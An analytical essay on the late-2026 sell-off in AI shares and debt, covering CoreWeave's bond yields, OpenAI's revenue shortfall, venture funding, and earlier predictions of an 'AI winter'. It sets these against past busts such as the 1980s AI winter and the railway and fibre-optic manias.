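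Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but these aren't evidence of outside demand because the money came from the chipmaker itself. The investment can still be sensible if the developer uses the chips to build something people want. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

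### From October to 4 December

The selling started in October. In the month to 23 October, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 14% and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 38%. The yield on bonds CoreWeave issued in June rose from 9.675% to about 15% by mid-October, according to a Reuters report summarised in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

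A bond's yield rises when its price falls. On 12 November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 traded at 82.25% of face value, according to prices in Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave's Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. A buyer who paid $82.25 would receive $9.75 of interest a year, or 11.9% of the purchase price, plus a gain of $17.75 if CoreWeave repaid the full $100 in 2031. Investors wanted this return because they thought CoreWeave might not repay.

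On 30 October the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 2.9%. Its worst day was 20 November. It dropped 5.28%, erasing its gains for the year, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading at an offer price of $83, AFP reported in Daily Sabah. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge also released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November.

By 25 November, CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded almost 18%, and Anthropic's shares were well below the offer price, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default had reached record highs, though a record for a company like Alphabet can still be low. Earlier that month, insuring $10 million of debt for a year cost about $1.1 million for CoreWeave, $298,000 for Oracle and $139,000 for Nvidia.

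Prices then recovered. Anthropic's shares rose 16% to $106.45 on 30 November, according to *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. By 3 December they were 45% above the offer price, at about $120. The Nasdaq ended November at 24,479, down 3.8% for the month and about 6.6% below its level on 29 October, before the fall on the 30th.

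The recovery was interrupted on 3 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. According to the full story, which appears in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), OpenAI ended November with $50 billion of annualised revenue. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, which implies a forecast of about $62 billion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, though OpenAI's finance chief had already confirmed a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September.

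The next day, shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10%, and the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix lost more than 6%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Futures on the Nasdaq 100, which are bets on the future share prices of the largest Nasdaq companies, fell 2.6%.

The size of the fall depends a lot on the measure. AFP calculated that the seven best-known American technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks. But the whole index fell 6.6%, which is small compared with the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost almost 80%. Lenders to CoreWeave had far more reason to worry than a typical shareholder in technology companies.

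### What caused the fall

News reports named five causes. Two of them, the midterm elections and the crisis at Nvidia, came too late to have started it.

The Democrats won the elections on 3 November, and voters decided on local measures to restrict data centres. Investors expected tougher regulation and slower construction. Goldman Sachs estimated that bans could affect 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, much of it in Texas. Such bans could hurt companies that have already bought chips and need somewhere to install them. But opposing a nearby data centre does not mean believing that the technology doesn't work.

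Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive around 12 November, amid a scandal that included allegations of chip smuggling, and the company rehired him within two weeks. His departure had nothing to do with the quality of AI models, but it unsettled investors in Nvidia, which many other companies depend on.

Interest rates don't explain the timing well either. Higher rates make future profits worth less today and borrowing more expensive, which especially hurts companies that borrow to build. But AI shares rose on 30 November, when traders fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week. And when AI shares were falling in October, US government bond prices rose, so their yields fell.

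Debt is a better explanation, since CoreWeave's bonds fell early and steeply, but not a complete one. Lenders worry about large debts mainly when they doubt that the borrower will earn enough to repay them, so worries about debt were partly worries about revenue.

The remaining explanation, doubt about returns, fits the evidence best. Dell's shares fell 7.2% on 25 November even though it had just raised its annual forecasts for revenue and profit. Investors must have been reacting to something other than that year's sales, most likely doubt that the spending behind them could continue. The sell-off after the OpenAI report is the clearest case because it followed specific news about revenue.

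Of these causes, only the one reported at OpenAI involves a particular model. The Journal's sources said sales stalled largely because GPT-6.2, released after the successful GPT-6, had a lacklustre debut. They did not claim that it had the technical weaknesses critics emphasise, such as failing when conditions change or misunderstanding cause and effect. Customers may have found it little better than its predecessor or a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut prices on some models, which lowers revenue unless customers use those models more.

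Anthropic had a similar experience in the third quarter, when users disliked some of its models and OpenAI did well. Mowshowitz links that to Anthropic's slower growth. If customers move their spending between developers, one company can miss its target without anyone losing faith in the technology. Anthropic's prospectus reports that, as of September, existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They would be unlikely to do that if the models kept failing in use.

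There could still be an indirect connection. Revenue might be disappointing because companies don't trust AI with work in changing conditions, so they never buy the larger systems that investors have paid for. The accounts don't support this explanation, but they can't rule it out, because they don't record sales that never happened. Slow reorganisation, high prices or competition would produce the same figures.

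### Has the money for research fallen?

The best early evidence on whether the fall has reached research is in venture capital, where investors can stop quickly.

Investors put $159 billion into start-ups worldwide in the third quarter, 53% more than a year earlier, according to Crunchbase figures in The Legal 500's *Q3 2026* (2026). About a third of it went to 27 companies. No comparable total exists yet for the fourth quarter, but several countries and regions have figures for November, midway through the market fall.

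European technology companies raised €11.9 billion in November, up from €6 billion in October, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). The largest deal was $5 billion for Isomorphic Labs, a British company that uses AI to discover drugs. Without it, the total would have been about €7.4 billion, still more than in October. The number of deals fell by 7%.

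According to Journal du Net's *Les start-up françaises ont levé 680 millions d'euros en novembre* (2026), French start-ups raised €680 million in November 2026, about the same as in October, and AI companies received three-quarters of it. But one robotics company, Genesis AI, raised €455 million of the total. The remaining €225 million was less than the €355 million that all French start-ups had raised in November 2025.

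Funding in Israel looks a little weaker. Start-ups there raised over $900 million in November, according to Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026), compared with an average of about $1.2 billion a month from January to September. The figures come from different counts and cover all technology, so this may not be a real fall in AI funding.

These totals show no general withdrawal by venture investors, but they depend heavily on a few very large deals, some of which were probably negotiated before the market fell. The venture firm Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, is trying to raise $6.2 billion for new funds, according to Private Equity International's *Khosla seeks $6.2bn for three new funds, including $4bn for 10th flagship*. Whether it succeeds will be a better test of investors' current opinion than a deal agreed in September.

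The large developers have plenty of money for now. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its flotation, which raised $81 billion according to the Journal, or $91 billion according to AFP. Even at the lower figure, its cash would cover almost twelve years of computing at the first-half rate with no revenue, but that rate will rise sharply as its new contracts begin. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September. It has since had to lower its fundraising target from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

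If revenue fell short, a developer would have to cut whatever spending its contracts allowed. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing, so it could end up cutting researchers' jobs first. But it could then give the remaining researchers the computing power that customers weren't using. A wider glut would also make computing cheaper for universities, which could help researchers there much as cheap workstations once helped neural-network researchers.

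There is no glut yet. Moody's reports that manufacturers have sold almost all of their AI memory for 2027 and 2028. CoreWeave has said it won't issue more unsecured debt at current yields, but it raised the lower end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $35 billion to $37 billion. It was arranging a $4 billion loan at an expected 7% to 7.5%, so some lenders were still willing to lend to it on safer terms.

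None of these figures covers public grants, university posts or the number of researchers at each company. Those usually change more slowly than share prices because governments and universities set budgets at most once a year. In the 1980s, DARPA made its deep cuts after conference attendance had already peaked. It is therefore too early to conclude from November's funding that research is safe.

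### Pauses for safety

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slowdown in developing advanced models (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026).

Anthropic still had faith in the technology when it delayed its model. Otherwise it would have been trying to get out of its computing contracts instead of signing more, and its investors would not have bought $81 billion of new shares.

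A long pause could still cause financial trouble. Anthropic has to pay for the computing it has reserved whether or not it has a new model to sell, and customers can move to a competitor that didn't pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, which suggests the company takes this risk seriously.

### The 1970s, the late 1980s and 2026

The three periods differ most in who pays and how much customers buy.

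| | 1970s | Late 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | American defence and science agencies, and Britain's Science Research Council | Companies buying expert systems, start-up investors, and governments | A few very large technology companies, with lenders and shareholders |
| Number of funders | Very few | Many companies, but few government programmes | Few large spenders, but many investors behind them |
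| Revenue | Almost none | Perhaps $1 billion of company spending on AI in 1985, much of it internal | About $27 billion at Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter alone |
| Specialised hardware | Not a factor in the cuts | Lisp machines, which cheaper workstations replaced | AI chips and related equipment, about 80% of a data centre's cost |
| Spread to research | Severe for machine translation and British AI, though the field as a whole grew | DARPA made deep cuts, and conference attendance fell for over ten years | No general fall in venture funding by November, with grants and hiring slower to respond |

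The 1970s are the weakest precedent because today's developers would still have billions of dollars in sales if investors stopped funding them, though not enough to meet all their commitments.

The late 1980s are a closer parallel to today, because companies were buying AI for their own use. But Lisp machines lost to mass-produced computers, and today's AI chips are already mass-produced. The danger for chipmakers is that a handful of customers stop buying.

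The AI industry depends on a few customers, so it is more fragile in 2026 than it looks from its revenue. If Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all halved their spending, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers would be affected within months. Some of these companies also run large research laboratories, so their managers would set research budgets under the same financial pressure.

### Railways and fibre-optic cables

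Investors can lose nearly everything on a technology that succeeds. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, but people kept using the railways. People also kept using them in the United States, where companies built too many lines and contributed to financial panics later in the century.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. Companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks, but by 2001 less than 10% of the fibre-optic cable laid in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others collapsed. Internet traffic later filled the spare cable, and investors who had bought bankrupt networks cheaply did well. Demand eventually matched the forecasts, but too late for the people who had borrowed money because of them.

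These busts are a better guide than the AI winters to what might happen if spending on data centres proves excessive. The technology worked in both cases, so its survival didn't depend on the original investors getting their money back. However, a railway can keep running without new research, so neither case shows what would happen to AI research.

AI investors would also have less to salvage. Track and cable stayed useful for decades, but a chip bought in 2026 may be worth little by 2030. Someone who bought a bankrupt data centre in 2030 would mainly get a building and a connection to the electricity grid. The connection might be worth more than the building, because getting one can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to Moody's.

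## Surveys, forecasts and earlier predictions of a winter

Company accounts record past spending, so finding out what companies will spend next requires asking the people who control the budgets. In mid-2026, companies that buy AI were still planning to spend more on it, but by November investors in AI suppliers wanted those suppliers to slow down. Commentators have warned of a third AI winter since at least 2018, so we can now check many of their predictions.

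### Companies that buy AI

In May, June and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to raise it over the next year.

Zero out of 180 is a strong result for a small sample. If 3% of all such executives had been planning cuts, a random sample of 180 would have had only a 0.4% chance of including none of them (0.97¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.004). But the executives answered before the market fell. Few managers volunteer to shrink their own budgets, so a finance director might also have answered differently.

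The answers also give the direction of spending but not the amount, so suppliers could lose money even if all the executives do what they said. If companies have equal budgets, and 73% raise theirs by 10% while the rest make no change, total spending grows by about 7%, far less than the suppliers need to pay for their data centres.

A year earlier, Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, had reported a much gloomier figure from an MIT survey, according to which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Pilots are small trials that companies run before deciding whether to adopt a tool. The figure came out shortly after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, and many people took it as proof that the critics had been right.

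A high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean the money was wasted. Suppose a company runs 20 pilots at $100,000 each and adopts the one that works, which saves it $3 million a year. Its failure rate is 95%, but it recovers the whole $2 million in eight months. The rate also depends on what counts as failure and how soon anyone checks, because a useful tool may take more than a few months to affect profits.

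The 95% figure was a poor guide to what companies would spend. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025.

In 2023, Marcus cited an S&P Global survey in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?* in which 31% of respondents were still at the pilot stage and 28% had an AI project running across the enterprise. He took this as a bad sign for revenue, but pilots usually outnumber full deployments when a technology is new, whether or not it later succeeds.

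The research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls, according to *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026). Total spending could still rise if the surviving projects grow.

Stringham, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, gives two examples of how results can vary. The payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI to cut the cost of customer service. In 2025 it admitted that it had gone too far and said it planned to hire people again. At IKEA an AI assistant took over routine queries, and the company retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers, many of them as remote interior design advisers. Klarna's reversal, which critics of AI often mention, is one case and doesn't show how many other companies are pulling back.

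### Fund managers in November 2026

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month. Between 6 and 12 November 2026, 169 fund managers responsible for $461 billion responded, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Of the managers, 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that the October figure was 30%.

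The 52% is the share of managers who answered yes, not the probability of a cut. All of them could answer yes if each thought a cut was 51% likely. The jump of 22 percentage points in a month suggests the managers were mostly reacting to the news. Share prices had fallen in October, and the midterm elections were three days before the survey opened.

A cut by one company might not matter much either. If Microsoft reduced its planned $170 billion of spending by a tenth, the $17 billion cut would be about 2% of what Moody's expects the six largest spenders to invest in 2026. The other five could offset it by spending 3% more.

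A record net 38% of managers thought companies were investing too much, meaning that the share who said "too much" exceeded the share who said "too little" by 38 percentage points. UDN's *美銀美林：基金經理人科技股配置寫20年最大降幅* reports that when the bank asked what companies should do with their cash, 42% wanted stronger balance sheets, 33% wanted more money for shareholders, and only 16% wanted more capital expenditure.

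In November 2025, 53% of fund managers already thought AI shares were in a bubble, and 29% wanted more capital expenditure, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. Fund managers can sell their shares but don't set company budgets, and quarterly capital expenditure at five of the largest technology companies more than doubled over roughly the next year.

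Even in November 2026, more managers still held above-benchmark positions in technology stock than below-benchmark ones. The gap was 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October, the biggest monthly fall since 2006, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. The Nasdaq was the managers' top pick for best-performing stock index in 2027, and only 3% expected a recession. They seem to have wanted less spending on data centres without expecting the industry to collapse, although they answered a week before the Nasdaq's worst day.

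Michael Hartnett, the bank's investment strategist, thought prices would fall further because the survey's respondents were not fearful enough. Other banks disagreed. Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 index of large American companies to rise 17% over the next twelve months, and Morgan Stanley's strategists thought the spending boom could make 2027 a good year for taking risks.

### People who work on AI

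Staff at AI developers are much more optimistic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. He thinks more than 95% should have said yes, even if they weren't certain, because he considers such a discovery clearly more likely than not.

Anthropic's staff know more than outsiders about what its models can do, but people who doubt the technology are less likely to work there. Inside knowledge didn't help much in 1984, when several members of the Austin panel, including DARPA's own representative, thought research funding would probably hold up. DARPA made deep cuts a few years later.

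### Warnings from 2018 to 2020

Marcus's 2018 essay warned that the field might suffer a sharp downturn if driverless cars disappointed. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) fairly reported this as a risk that came from overselling. The Next Web presented it as an impending winter and claimed that Marcus wanted researchers to abandon deep learning and start over, although he had proposed keeping it as one tool among several. Predictions can easily become more definite when repeated, so it is only fair to judge them by their original wording.

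On that wording, the late arrival of driverless cars without a downturn doesn't refute Marcus, who had only written that one could follow.

Mind Matters' *AI Winter Is Coming* (2018) claimed that roughly every decade since the late 1960s, a promising wave of AI had crashed and research funding had collapsed. The historical record supports two winters at most, and the first is doubtful. In August 2019 Sebastian Schuchmann published an essay on the probability of an approaching winter. Salem Press later used the essay as a source document for students and wrote that, at the start of the 2020s, a number of prominent researchers thought a new winter was beginning.

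The BBC put the question to AI researchers in January 2020. Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* (2020) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that companies that stood to benefit had somewhat overhyped AI in the 2010s. That isn't a prediction of a winter, since a field can be overhyped and keep growing.

No winter came. OpenAI released GPT-3 later in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and investment grew enormously. The people who expected a winter were largely right that driverless cars and similar projects had disappointed, but they wrongly assumed that nothing would replace those projects as a reason to invest.

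*The Third AI Summer* (Kautz, 2020) summarises a lecture that the computer scientist Henry Kautz gave in February 2020 on the history of three periods of optimism about AI, the latest based on machine learning. An online profile, Seven Mental's *Henry Kautz*, gives his main claim as "there will be no third winter". He expected AI to develop by combining neural networks with symbolic methods based on explicit rules. His example was AlphaGo, which mastered Go with a neural network and a conventional search procedure.

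Kautz's prediction has held so far, and the recent mathematical proofs fit his reasoning quite well, because a language model wrote them and a symbolic program checked them. But the prediction has no end date, so it could still prove wrong at any time and can never be fully confirmed.

### Marcus since 2022

In March 2022 Marcus published another well-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus. He suggested that developers might already be running into the limits of scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. He cited research in which larger models became more fluent but hardly more truthful. The essay doesn't predict a winter.

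In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus later listed the essay's six claims, including that language models would go on inventing facts and that reliability would remain a problem. Both have held up. In July 2026 Buzzard was still complaining that models filled gaps in proofs with plausible-sounding text. However, the essay sets no level of performance that would prove these claims wrong, so a model that made a tenth as many mistakes would still be consistent with them.

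The claim about diminishing returns is easier to test. Epoch AI's index suggests that it is wrong for AI as a whole, although the index can't show whether models trained only on text have stopped improving. Marcus has conceded that he didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. He thinks the essay was right in most other respects, which is a generous assessment given that its title includes the phrase "hitting a wall".

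Marcus's predictions about money are more specific. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), he warned that the whole field, at its valuations at the time, could end fairly quickly. Soon afterwards he added that no developer would have much of a technical advantage over its rivals.

| Marcus's warning in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and growth of 1,000 times was very speculative | Anthropic and OpenAI earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $107 billion |
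| OpenAI could find it hard to justify its $29 billion valuation | OpenAI was trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion, after lowering its target |
| OpenAI would lose its lead, and there would be price wars | Anthropic earned more than OpenAI, and both had cut some prices |
| Profits would be hard to make | Anthropic had made one quarterly operating profit, and OpenAI had large losses |

If the rumoured revenue was $500 million, these two developers alone now take in more than 200 times as much. Marcus was badly wrong about the valuation, at least for three years, but right about competition. An industry's sales can grow enormously while its companies struggle to make a profit, as has often happened with airlines.

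Marcus continued to look for signs that the boom was ending. *First sign of GenAI Winter?* (Marcus, 2024) pointed to a fall in seed funding, the first money investors put into a start-up. A later post, *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, cited a 17.75% fall in Nvidia's shares since the start of the year and reports that Microsoft was pulling out of data-centre contracts. In September 2025 he called the excitement over a deal between Oracle and OpenAI "peak bubble". He was right about Oracle, whose shares had fallen about 61% by mid-November 2026, but spending on data centres continued to rise for at least another year.

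During a sell-off of technology shares in August 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted a much better forecast, which correctly predicted that this would be "a false AI Winter".

The false alarms are evidence against a high yearly risk of a winter, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. If the risk had been 30% a year from 2018 to 2025, the chance of getting through those eight years without a winter would have been about 6% (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). At 5% a year, it would have been 66%.

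### A probability for 2030

Hardly anyone who predicts a winter gives a probability, a deadline and a definition. One exception came out of an argument in early 2023, when William Eden forecast a winter in a Twitter thread. He argued that AI systems were too unreliable, that the computing power available for training probably wouldn't grow more than another hundredfold, and that AI products wouldn't make much money.

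A researcher in AI governance replied in March that year, giving a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. The researcher named three plausible technical causes: larger models might stop improving, models might still fail on cases outside their training distribution, or developers might run out of good data. These closely match the technical steps in the argument for a third winter. The researcher thought none of them very likely, and added that plenty of valuable work lies within the training distribution anyway.

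A 5% chance over nearly eight years is about 0.7% a year. The historical rate is higher, at about 3% a year, based on two winters in the roughly 67 years before the forecast. That rate would give a 21% chance over the same period, or about 11% if only the winter of the late 1980s is counted. Two events are far too few for a reliable rate, but the researcher must have believed that AI had become much more robust. The researcher's main reason was that AI now produced impressive results that many people used.

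Nobody can score the forecast until the end of 2030, and a single outcome won't show whether 5% was reasonable. The definition would also count a halving of all AI investment that lasted a year as a winter, even if research budgets stayed the same. Yet if the five technology companies' capital expenditure halved from its latest level, they would still be spending slightly more than they did a year earlier.

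### Dates that optimists missed

Optimists have also often been wrong about dates. The first three forecasts below come from Mind Matters and Marcus's essays of 2022 and 2023, and the fourth comes from the reply to Eden.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015: a fully autonomous car on the road | 2018 | Waymo's taxis were giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning better than radiologists | 2021 | No radiologist had lost a job to it by 2022, according to Marcus |
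| Dario Amodei, 2023: artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years | 2025 or 2026 | No agreed test exists |
| The reply to Eden, 2023: ChatGPT and many similar systems profitable | 2024 or 2025 | OpenAI still had large operating losses in late 2026 |

These outcomes are less clear than they look. Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, predicted how well programs would read scans, but Marcus answered with a fact about radiologists' jobs. Radiologists could keep their jobs even if a program read scans better, because they have other work to do. OpenAI's losses include the cost of developing new models, so ChatGPT itself might still bring in more than it costs to run. The recent mathematical proofs cover only one kind of task, while AGI usually means AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

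Musk was right that driverless cars would arrive but wrong by several years about when. Investors can still lose money during such a delay, as they did on fibre-optic cable.

Some recent forecasts are too hedged to check. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* on 19 November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, and that it might not. This honestly describes his uncertainty, but no outcome could show that he was wrong.

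### Marcus and Cahn on the fall of 2026

On 13 November 2026, during the market fall, Marcus claimed in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that events were finally proving him right. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he had expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he concluded that the current AI bubble was probably over.

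Marcus's argument relied heavily on Nvidia, which had been financing its own customers. He expected Colette Kress, who took over temporarily when Jensen Huang resigned, to make fewer of these deals. Companies that rent out AI computing power would then be in trouble, and Anthropic might have difficulty selling its shares. But Huang soon returned, and Anthropic sold its shares. Marcus may still be right about the weaker companies, since Anthropic's share sale doesn't help CoreWeave repay its debts.

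The investor David Cahn took a different view on 30 November in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026). He agreed that capital expenditure had become unsustainable and thought the fall in share prices was probably just beginning. But he insisted that the spending boom and the technology were separate, and that the technology had never been stronger. He listed recent progress in chip design, circuit boards and battery research, and described start-ups whose products improved as soon as they switched to the newest model.

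Cahn invests in young companies, so he sees some results before the public does, but he also gains if other people share his optimism. Much of his evidence consists of demonstrations and companies' own announcements. Marcus cites studies that found little return on AI spending, but these studies have the same problems as the 95% figure. Neither offers good evidence about what the typical customer gets from AI.

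Marcus and Cahn agree about most of the finances. Marcus thinks developers have never shown that they can survive without outside money, partly because their products are unreliable and easy to copy. Cahn thinks customers will want more AI as it improves, even if the people who paid for the data centres lose money. If AI companies had to charge enough to cover all their costs, Marcus would presumably expect many customers to leave and Cahn would expect most to stay. Companies haven't had to do that yet, so the fall in share prices can't show whether Marcus or Cahn is right.

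Cahn is the more worried of the two about start-ups. When money became scarce in 2022, software companies survived by cutting staff. A software company with $10 million of revenue and an 80% gross margin can break even by cutting its other costs to $8 million. AI start-ups have few staff and spend most of their money on computing. If one with the same revenue spends $12 million on computing to serve its customers, it loses money even with no staff. Unless it raises prices or switches to a cheaper model, it needs new investment.

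That investment may be hard to find. According to Cahn, many venture funds spent their entire budgets in 2026, and the institutions that fund them may not want to invest more after Christmas. The funding figures for November, which showed no general withdrawal, come too early to test this. Cahn might be wrong about the timing, as he admits he has been before. But if he is right, many AI start-ups could fail in 2027 even as the models they use keep improving.
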